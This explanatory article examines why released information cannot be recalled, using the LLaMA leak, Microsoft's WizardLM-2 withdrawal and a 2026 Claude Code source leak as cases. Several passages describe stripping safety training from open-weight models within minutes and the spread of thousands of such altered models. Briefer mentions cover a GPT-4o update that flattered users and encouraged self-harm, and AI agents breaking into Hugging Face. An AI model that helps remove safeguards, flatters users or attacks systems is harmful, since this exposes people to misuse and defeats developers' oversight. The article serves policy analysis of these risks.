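# Informational irreversibility: why released knowledge and capabilities cannot be recalled, and how far this is a matter of degree

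## What it means for information to be irreversible

Informational irreversibility is the extent to which the effects of releasing information remain after the best available effort to undo them. A release is any event that puts information beyond its holder's control, as when a journal prints a paper, an employee leaks a file, or a company shows in public that a technique works. Irreversibility is a problem wherever true information can help someone do harm. Nuclear physicists, virologists and computer security researchers have argued about it for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now argue about it too, mostly over model weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine what an AI model does. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that nobody can recall weights once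 a developer has released them for download.

Whether a release of information is irreversible depends on what the word means, and people who use it seldom define it. The legal scholar Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, complained of poor definitions and pointed out that, because time flows, any loss is in a sense irreversible. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) found 91 articles that made substantive use of either term, about three quarters of which gave no definition. Some researchers used "irreversible" categorically, for changes that nothing could reverse, such as an extinction, while others used it relatively, for changes that nobody could reverse within a period that matters to people.

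In *Irreversible Social Change*, Pols and Romijn (2013) make the relative sense precise by defining irreversibility for a particular party, so that some changes count as irreversible and others do not. A change is irreversible for a party if its effects will last the party's lifetime or longer, if the party lacks the means to undo them and cannot acquire those means, and if the change either destroys something that has no substitute or creates something that has no equivalent. A new law may be irreversible for a citizen and easily reversible for the government that passed it. The clause about creation matters for information because a release adds something to the world, as the production of nuclear waste does, and destroys only a secret. Pols and Romijn also note that an irreversible change need not be harmful, and a censor who wants to withdraw a medical discovery faces the same difficulty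 as a government that wants to withdraw a weapon design.

Information can be irreversible in the sense that nobody can recall it, whether by takedown, retraction or court order, or in the sense that nobody can undo its effects. Nobody can make people forget a leaked password, but the owner can make the leak worthless within a minute by changing the password. Conversely, a burglar who returns a stolen floor plan after the burglary has given up the information, but the victim has still lost the jewellery. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, is concerned with effects and calls a loss irreparable when nothing can be done, or not enough, to restore the earlier state, while Bengio and colleagues' statement about weights concerns recall.

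### Why recall fails

Recall fails mainly because copying costs almost nothing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes what some researchers call the "copy problem": once someone has downloaded a paper, they can copy and reshare it even after the host has removed the original. The original holder also cannot see the copies. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares encrypted data with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened has clearly given up its contents, but someone who returns a file, or swears to have deleted it, may have kept an identical copy that no inspection of the returned file would reveal.

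A single surviving copy of a file is enough to supply everyone again. Suppose 1,000 people hold a file and each independently deletes it on request with probability 0.99. On average ten copies remain, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. At the same rate of compliance, the chance of removing every copy rises to 37% with 100 holders and 90% with 10. For an even chance with 1,000 holders, each would have to delete with probability 0.9993.

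The assumption that all holders behave alike is optimistic, because the people who most want to misuse a file are presumably the least likely to delete it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* raises a similar worry about legal tools against copying, such as intellectual property rights, contracts and criminal law. These tools work imperfectly, especially across borders, and they may restrain law-abiding people at home while law-breakers and foreigners keep copying.

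The one known way to prove deletion does not help with released information. It relies on the fact that nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam used this fact to design an encrypted message whose recipient can prove they have deleted it, because the measurement that produces the proof also destroys the information needed to read the message later. In *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, Kalai and Raizes (2026) extend the method to senders who have only ordinary computers. They also repeat the point that nobody can enforce the erasure of ordinary encrypted data, because whoever stores the data can always copy it undetectably. Even the quantum guarantee protects only a message that the recipient has not yet been able to decrypt, since someone who has both the message and the key can read the message and write it down.

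Bengio and colleagues judge that takedowns from hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face still significantly hinder many casual misusers, though a motivated person can find a copy that someone has rehosted or stored. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observed in a 2024 report that a model's size affects how well takedown requests work, since large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. The agency also mentioned that the French company Mistral AI had released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that leaves no single party in control. A recall usually achieves at most partial containment, which means keeping information from some people, or for some time, without removing it from the world.

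A state that handed over a weapon design would still have the design, unlike a state that surrendered its enriched uranium. Inspectors can also weigh and seal uranium. The guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) call for them to verify highly enriched material every month, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify...* (2026). Inspectors can still lose track of it. Iran has kept them out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know where more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, as reported in Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el regreso de inspectores a sus instalaciones nucleares* (2026). But the agency knows roughly how much is missing, the uranium can only be in one place at a time, and negotiators can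 bargain over its surrender.

### What gets released

Information that leaves its holder's control may be a finding, a usable artefact or a demonstration. A finding is knowledge about the world, such as a weakness in a type of lock. A usable artefact, such as a program or a set of model weights, does some of the work for its user. A demonstration shows only that something can be done.

The usual vocabulary for the dangers comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard without any such detail. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all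 the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a potent idea or piece of data, even one already in print. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, so a hint about where to look helps.

Artefacts are mostly data hazards. A finding may be a data hazard or an idea hazard, depending on how much detail comes with it. A demonstration is almost purely an idea hazard. Bostrom remarks that merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. A demonstration also creates an attention hazard, because rivals learn which line of work gets results.

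The differences affect what a recall could target. An artefact is a file, which a platform can at least stop serving. A finding also stays in the memory of everyone who has read and understood it. After a demonstration, there may be nothing to delete, because rival laboratories would still know that the project was feasible even if a government confiscated every document.

Attempts to recall information can also make matters worse by attracting attention. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull but which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, warn that a public row over whether a result should have been published publicises the result and reveals to bad actors which approaches experts consider dangerous. They give two historical cases in which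 signs of concern, without any information about methods, prompted a biological weapons programme. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful and started its own programme. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one too.

The more people know something, the harder it is to keep secret before release or to recall afterwards. The 2018 essay *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* notes that a single well-meaning scientist can release a hazard irretrievably. If 1,000 people know something and each independently keeps quiet with probability 0.99, the secret almost certainly gets out. The essay adds that each later citation or link does a little more damage by making the technical details easier to find, and its author omits citations from one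 passage for that reason.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and copy. Tacit knowledge is skill that they learn by practice and from one another. Documents only partly capture it, and the history of nuclear weapon design suggests that a group can lose it.

### Irreversibility as a degree

Since recall so rarely succeeds, what separates one release from another is how much harm follows. A simple formula shows what that depends on:

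Total harm = the sum over time of a(t) × u(t) × (1 − c(t))

Here a(t) is the share of actors who have access to the item at time t, counting only those who might misuse it. u(t) is the harm the item would newly enable if all of them had it, and c(t) is the share of that harm blocked by countermeasures. A countermeasure is anything that reduces the harm without removing the information, such as a software patch or an antitoxin. Partial containment lowers a, and countermeasures raise c. Decay of relevance, which is an item's loss of usefulness as better alternatives appear or its targets disappear, lowers u. Because the three terms multiply, enough progress on any one of them keeps the harm small. But this progress reduces only the future part of the sum and does not repair harm already done.

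Publishing information does not automatically give people access to it. GitHub told NTIA that even for content posted publicly on the internet "the default state is obscurity", and that wide availability depends on whether people find the content and pass it on. They must then be able to use it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders. For attackers, much depends on whether they will read the research, understand it, and have the resources it does not provide. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

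The word "newly" in the definition of u makes it a measure of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible without it. If an attacker would soon have found the same thing independently, the release adds little. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this as a formula for AI models. Suppose an actor without access would obtain an adequate substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year, by theft, independent development or any other route. The capability a release adds for that actor after t years is then q × e^(−λt), where q is the item's full usefulness and e^(−λt) is the probability that the actor would still lack a substitute. Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years. For opportunists with no other route, λ is close to zero and the added capability hardly shrinks. After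 a few years, a release may therefore give an intelligence agency little added capability while still giving an amateur nearly all of it, so a careful estimate would add up the harm group by group.

Commey's model includes more than the formula above. It discounts the future, weighs the benefits of release against the harms, and subtracts a separate one-time loss for the consequences of persistent copies that nobody can recall. The formula above leaves out benefits, so it cannot be used to determine whether a release is worthwhile.

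Judging each release only by the risk it adds also has a weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase. Shevlane and Dafoe raise a related objection to the common defence that another group would soon have published anyway. Because every group can say this of every other, they argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

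c differs greatly between fields. Software developers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, which Shevlane and Dafoe give as the reason that disclosing software flaws often favours defence. They contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. Its author knew of no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the master-key system, which is expensive and has to be done building by building.

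Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release causes harm at a rate that starts at 10 units a year and falls smoothly, halving every year. The total harm over all time would be 10 ÷ ln 2, or about 14.4 units. Suppose also that a countermeasure arrives at the end of the first year and blocks 90% of the harm from then on. About 7.2 units of harm have occurred by then. Another 7.2 would have followed, but only a tenth of that still occurs, so the total is about 7.9 units. This is about 55% of the harm that would have occurred without the countermeasure, and that percentage is one measure of how irreversible the release was.

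In this example, acting earlier lowers the total more than acting more thoroughly. A perfect countermeasure at the end of the first year would lower it only from 7.9 to 7.2, while the same 90% countermeasure six months earlier would lower it to about 5.2. Halving access from the first day, with no countermeasure, would also give 7.2.

The illustration assumes that u falls, but it can also rise. Lewis and colleagues point out that information becomes more hazardous when a technique needed to misuse it gets cheaper. Bostrom described such a case in 2011, when the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already public and machines for synthesising DNA were becoming better and easier to obtain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes another way this can happen with open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone may download.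 Once one person has stripped the safeguards from such a model, they can share the altered version with many others who could not have made it. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer who withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but cannot recall them after release. This asymmetry gives waiting what economists call option value. If u stayed at its starting level instead of halving, the 90% countermeasure would still let through one unit of harm every year indefinitely.

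## Model weights: Meta's LLaMA leak and Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2

Meta and Microsoft have each tried to take back a language model whose weights had reached the public. Someone leaked Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and Microsoft's researchers published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 before they had finished testing it. Neither company got the weights out of circulation. Little harm has come to light from either release, probably in part because other developers soon gave away better models.

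### LLaMA

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and let researchers apply for copies. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta decided case by case on applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories. It imposed a noncommercial licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Approved applicants received the weights themselves, so containing them depended on every recipient following the terms. On March 3, a week after the announcement, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the whole package.

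A torrent is a small file that lists the pieces of a larger one and helps a computer find other people who have them. Each downloader also uploads pieces to others, so the larger file's availability soon stops depending on whoever posted the torrent. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

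On March 6, Meta began sending takedown requests to websites where users had posted copies. Vice reported that one repository was offline soon afterwards, and that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had cautioned users against uploading the weights. Meta also sought the removal of a Space, a small application that Hugging Face runs for a user. In *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member, osanseviero, told the Space's owner about the request and invited both sides to discuss it in public. The notice linked to a discussion of another LLaMA repository, but a later commenter complained that the link was dead.

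GitHub removed far more at once. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, named a single repository, llama-dl, and alleged that all or most of its forks (copies made by other users within GitHub) infringed too. Because the network had more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them. It could do so because it records which repository each fork came from.

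Nobody keeps such a record for a torrent or private hard drives, and by March 20 the torrent had been circulating for 17 days. Meta's requests made the model harder to find by searching the usual sites, but did not remove the copies people already had or stop them from sharing those copies with each other.

The requests and the licence did restrain people who wanted to stay within the rules. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, but held back its weights while they talked to Meta. The article concludes that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. It also describes a chatbot, built on the 13-billion-weight model, that users prompted to produce hate speech. Its maker pointed out that he had downloaded his copy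 legitimately, so Meta's vetting would not have prevented that misuse even without the leak.

In *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2023) expected LLaMA to end up mainly as proof that language models could run on consumer hardware, because its licence would push people towards a fully open successor. He added that the technology was "not going to be un-invented".

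### WizardLM-2

On April 15, 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 for anyone to download. According to Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The team apologised on April 16, saying that it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well and had accidentally skipped the required toxicity testing. It said it was completing the test quickly. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to the same two sites. The project's own Discord channel had a link to a list of mirrors.

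One of these copies was still on Hugging Face on July 26, 2026, more than 27 months after the withdrawal. Its page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, posted by the user alpindale, reproduced the developers' original description and linked to a re-upload of the smaller 7-billion-weight version. Hugging Face counted 9,808 downloads of the larger model in the preceding month. The model probably had fewer users than that, since one automated process can download the same files many times, but the count does show that people still wanted a model from early 2024.

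Microsoft was in a weaker legal position than Meta, which could at least allege infringement. The description that alpindale reproduced lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which irrevocably permits anyone to copy and redistribute the files.

The failure to recall WizardLM-2 probably did little harm. The team withdrew the model because they had missed a test, not because they had found a danger. They had also built it on Mixtral 8x22B, whose weights Mistral AI had already made public, so anyone who wanted a capable model to misuse could already get one of the same size. The release added only whatever risk came from the team's extra training.

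### What a developer loses with each copy

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can see how people use the model, change it for everyone at once, cut off a user, or withdraw it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and concludes that a developer permanently loses them when it releases the weights.

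The developer first loses the ability to monitor use, because a downloaded copy can run on a private machine that sends no data back. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It had banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and would probably never have learned of the misuse.

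*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models in a way that shows how developers lose the ability to fix or revoke a model once they release its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it could publish a better version but could not make anyone switch.

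Ordinary software has the same difficulty in a milder form. People have a reason to install security patches, because the patches protect their own computers. A safety fix to a language model mostly protects other people from the user. A user who wants the dangerous behaviour will keep the old file, so the fix mainly reaches users who were least likely to misuse the model.

AISI also counts the loss of control as a benefit, because users can build on an open-weight model knowing that no provider will alter or discontinue it, and can keep their data to themselves. Defenders benefit too. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified the work as an attack, CBS News reports. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a public letter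 that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Neither side disputes that a release is permanent. They disagree over whether open release raises the share of harm that countermeasures block by more than it raises the number of people who can do harm.

### Removing safeguards from released copies

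Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, which anyone with a released copy can edit. Casper and colleagues conclude that users can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model with enough further training, and that developers can at most hope to make this burdensome. It is not burdensome for most current models. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a licensed copy of a Financial Times report from May 2026, describes how journalists used a freely available tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The tool's author said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

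Few people need to use such a tool themselves, because they can download models that others have altered. Its author told the Financial Times that users had made more than 3,500 altered models with it and that others had downloaded these 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. Google responded that the problem was known and affected all open models.

Other counts show the same growth. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from the end of May, found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face under the most common label for this kind of alteration, up from about 600 in 2024. By October, CBS News found more than 8,000 under the same label. These are counts of files, and many are presumably variants of the same few models, so they are a better measure of how easy the alteration has become than of misuse.

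Removing a model's refusals makes it try to answer anything, which gives more people access to its dangerous capabilities but doesn't add to what it knows. Some developers therefore try to keep those capabilities out by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. Casper and colleagues report that this filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for simple tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests.

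### What hosts and hardware still contain

Most people get their models from a few large websites, which can refuse to host files. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Transformer, November 11), Stokel-Walker (2026) found that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left plenty of others up. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. GitHub, which has a similar policy, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports ongoing unlawful attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because the code has educational value.

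Even when one host bans a model, the files may only move to another site. In 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, banned models that people had trained to generate images of particular real people. It gave uploaders a short period before removal, and this notice prompted users to make copies. 404 Media reported that users spent that time organising an archive on Discord, and that more than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face.

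A person who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. LLaMA's hardware requirements dropped within days because programmers could compress the weights. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces quality somewhat but shrinks the four models to roughly 3.5, 6.5, 16.5 and 32.5 gigabytes. Willison ran the 13-billion-weight model on a laptop, and another user ran the largest on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. On March 12, nine days after the leak, Artem Andreenko got LLaMA running on a hobbyist's computer, a Raspberry Pi with four gigabytes of memory.

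Compression would shrink today's largest open models less, because their developers already use it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was released in a compressed format and still takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which summarises a report by the Firefox developer Mozilla, says that Mozilla's setup for running the model calls for 64 or more specialised chips. Mozilla describes such models as open but says that most people who hold them cannot run them. On the general capability index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

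People who don't own the necessary hardware can rent it cheaply. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack, in which the model processes 100 million units of text, would cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at advertised prices, compared with $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5. Renting restores some control, because a cloud company can watch for misuse and close an account. But that control now belongs to whichever company owns the chips, and a user banned by one company can take the same weights to another.

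The hardware barrier also gets lower with time. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip match the performance of the best models from a year earlier or less. If this August 2025 finding still holds, people with an ordinary gaming computer have to wait about a year to run a model as capable as the current best.

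### How fast released weights lose relevance

When Meta announced LLaMA, it compared well with the best-known language models of the time. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks tested, DeepMind's Chinchilla on all but one, and Google's PaLM on all but two. Willison (2023), in *24th February 2023*, quoted Meta's paper on the day of the announcement as saying that even the 13-billion-weight model outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks at a tenth of the size.

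The lead was brief. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than any of these, on March 14, eleven days after the leak. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, that first version of GPT-4 scores 126 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 141. Their uncertainty ranges, 122 to 134 and 135 to 148, do not overlap. OpenAI designed the open model to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the kind that had run the largest LLaMA. So about two and a half years after the leak, someone with such a chip could download a model clearly better than GPT-4. By April 2026, the best open models had reached 152, and the closed GPT-5.5 scored 158.

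Meta itself hastened the decline in July 2024, when it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a far more capable successor to LLaMA, for anyone to download. It had sent out takedown notices for LLaMA sixteen months earlier.

A closed developer's restrictions keep a capability scarce only until open models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3, gives the most recent estimate of how long that takes. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, and nobody had done so in those 29 days.

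Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. These figures may understate the lag behind the best models in existence, because laboratories could have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Other groups measured different things and found somewhat longer lags:

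| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |

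The cyber estimates are the most informative for judging misuse, and they also show the longest lag between open and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. If this result holds up, open models lag further on sustained attacks than on the individual skills those attacks require.

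AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models had made in April 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate of 6 to 7 months suggests that the narrowing has at least paused, although the two groups use different tests.

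### Relative and absolute decay

LLaMA has lost nearly all its relevance in the sense that anyone who wants an open model can get a better one. This is relative decay, which depends on what other people have. Absolute decay would require the model itself to get worse, but weights do not wear out. The weights from March 2023 produce the same text as they did then, and run on cheaper machines. The closest thing to absolute decay is a change in the world that makes the model's output useless, for example when a software company repairs every flaw that the model can find.

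Relative decay protects people where an attacker competes with a defender who has newer tools. Cyberattacks are the clearest case. If a company has used a closed model to find and fix flaws in its own software, an attacker with an open model from the same period will find fewer. AISI therefore describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. This protects only defenders who use that time, since an old model works as well as ever against a system that nobody has updated. Spam and automated propaganda are similar to the extent that newer filters catch what older models write.

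Becoming outdated relative to newer models does not make a released model less dangerous when the task's difficulty is fixed and no defender is improving. A model that could write a threatening message in 2023 will still be able to in 2033. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Better image models do not help the children in those pictures, and recalling the models would not retrieve the pictures. Similarly, because chemistry does not change, a model that can reliably guide an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon will still be able to do so when it is five generations out of date.

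For misuses of this second kind, the lag between open and closed models matters only as a delay. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous ability today, work on a countermeasure starts immediately, and an open model matches the ability in four months. A software repair that takes one month is ready three months before the open model. If the countermeasure is a new vaccine or a national system for screening DNA orders, and takes two years, people are exposed for 20 months. A seven-month lag would reduce that to 17 months. With the original four-month lag, finishing the countermeasure a year sooner would reduce it to eight.

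Relative decay can also make the risk from open models as a whole look smaller than it is. For someone planning a crime, a better closed model is a poor substitute for an old open one, because its developer may refuse the request or report the account. The old model becomes irrelevant to such a person mainly when a newer open model is released. In Commey's terms, each new release gives opportunists the substitute they could not have developed themselves. LLaMA now enables almost no additional harm because the models that replaced it, which nobody can recall either, can do everything it could and more.

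## Source code: the Claude Code leak of March 2026

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, which lets a language model read files, run commands and edit software on a user's computer. The leaked code was the "harness", the software around the model that instructs it how to use other tools and sets its guardrails (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Bloomberg's *Claude Code leak* (2026) put the leak at about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. In February, Claude Code's sales were running at more than $2.5 billion a year.

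### How the code got out

Programmers write readable code, which a tool then compresses into a form that is hard to follow. Claude Code's users normally received only the compressed version. To trace errors, developers also keep a source map, a file that links the compressed code back to the original. According to Trend Micro, the toolkit Anthropic used makes source maps by default, and Anthropic had not listed them among the files to leave out of the package.

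Version 2.1.88 therefore went out on npm, the public registry from which developers install software, with a source map of roughly 60 megabytes. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that anyone could use the map to reconstruct the source. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes an easier route, which also required no break-in: the map pointed to a zip archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage.

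Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, soon found the file. A post on X with a link to the code had more than 30 million views by the next day, and within hours developers had copied the code to GitHub and were analyzing it. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that releasing a version involved a few manual steps and that the team had got one of them wrong. Anthropic withdrew the version, which stopped new downloads from npm but did not remove the copies people had already made.

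### One notice, 8,100 repositories

Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The law shields a website from liability for what its users post if the site promptly removes material when a copyright owner sends a valid notice. GitHub received Anthropic's notice late on March 31, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. The notice named one repository, posted by user nirholas, and nearly 100 of its forks. GitHub then disabled about 8,100 repositories.

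The difference comes from GitHub's rule on large fork networks, which it had applied to Meta's LLaMA notice. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* lets the claimant review only a representative number of forks, but requires them to swear that all or most of the forks in the network infringe. Anthropic had sworn this once before, after a smaller leak of Claude Code in February 2025, and GitHub (2025) disabled a network of 438 repositories.

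This time the network included projects that didn't contain the leaked code. Anthropic has a public Claude Code repository, without the source code, where it invites bug reports and fixes. According to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns*, a spokesperson said the repository named in the notice belonged to the same fork network. GitHub took down a fork in which one developer, known as Theo, had only proposed an edit to a public file. Cherny said the overreach was unintentional. Within hours, Anthropic had narrowed its request to the one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of the original number, and GitHub restored the rest.

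The figure of 8,100 is therefore a poor measure of how far the code had spread, because it includes repositories that never held the code and leaves out every copy outside that network. Similar accidents are likely under GitHub's rule. Van der Sar reported in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* that a November 2026 notice listing four files affected about 102,000 repositories, more than GitHub's takedowns had affected in all of 2025.

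The takedown contained the leak only partly, at best. PiunikaWeb found the leaked files harder to locate afterward, but the French article *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion* reported that several copies were still easy to find on GitHub. Others had appeared on Codeberg, which is based in Germany, where the American takedown procedure does not directly apply.

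### The overnight rewrite

Even if a notice had reached every host, the copyright owner could have had copied files removed but might have had no claim against a new program that did the same job. Copyright protects code as someone wrote it, not the ideas behind it. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, points out that protecting what code does requires a patent, which takes much longer to get.

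The developer Sigrid Jin (instructkr on GitHub) tested this limit before Anthropic's notice arrived. In *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), Jin recalls waking at 4 a.m. on March 31 to news of the leak. His girlfriend feared he could face legal action just for having the code on his machine. He used AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex to port the core features from TypeScript to Python, and published the result as claw-code before sunrise.

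The rewrite was less complete than some reports suggested. Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, writes that Jin translated the entire codebase, but Jin said that the early version was not yet a full replacement and had fewer working parts than the original. Most of the modules he listed either held inventories of commands and tools or printed summaries of the port's progress. Other programmers kept developing it, but in June its maintainers were telling people to use other projects for real work, according to *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026). By July the code was mostly in a third language, Rust.

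Jin called his version a "clean-room" rewrite. In a traditional clean room, one group studies a program and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the program, writes new code from that description. Any resemblance between the two programs then probably comes from their shared function. Jin had no such separation. By instructkr's own account, he had studied the exposed code, and the AI-run session began with reading the structure of the original. His instructions included a command for comparing the rewrite with a local copy of the leaked archive. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, quotes the objection that "the separation is architectural, not cognitive" and thinks the rewrite is probably a derivative work, which only the owner of the original may authorise.

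Ball notes, though, that people may generally study someone else's code, work out how it functions and write something similar. For Freire, the test is whether the new version contains protectable expression from the old one. A translation into another programming language can contain such expression, and in limited circumstances so can a program that copies no line literally but reproduces the original's structure.

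Anthropic's own use of AI complicates its copyright claim. Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code, and US copyright covers only what humans create. Freire expects Anthropic's rights to rest on how its engineers selected, arranged and organised what the AI produced. Jin said his port closely mirrored the original's top-level file layout, subsystem names, and lists of commands and tools. The port may therefore be most similar to the original where Anthropic's claim is strongest. But a court could decide that those features are purely functional, in which case copying them would be lawful.

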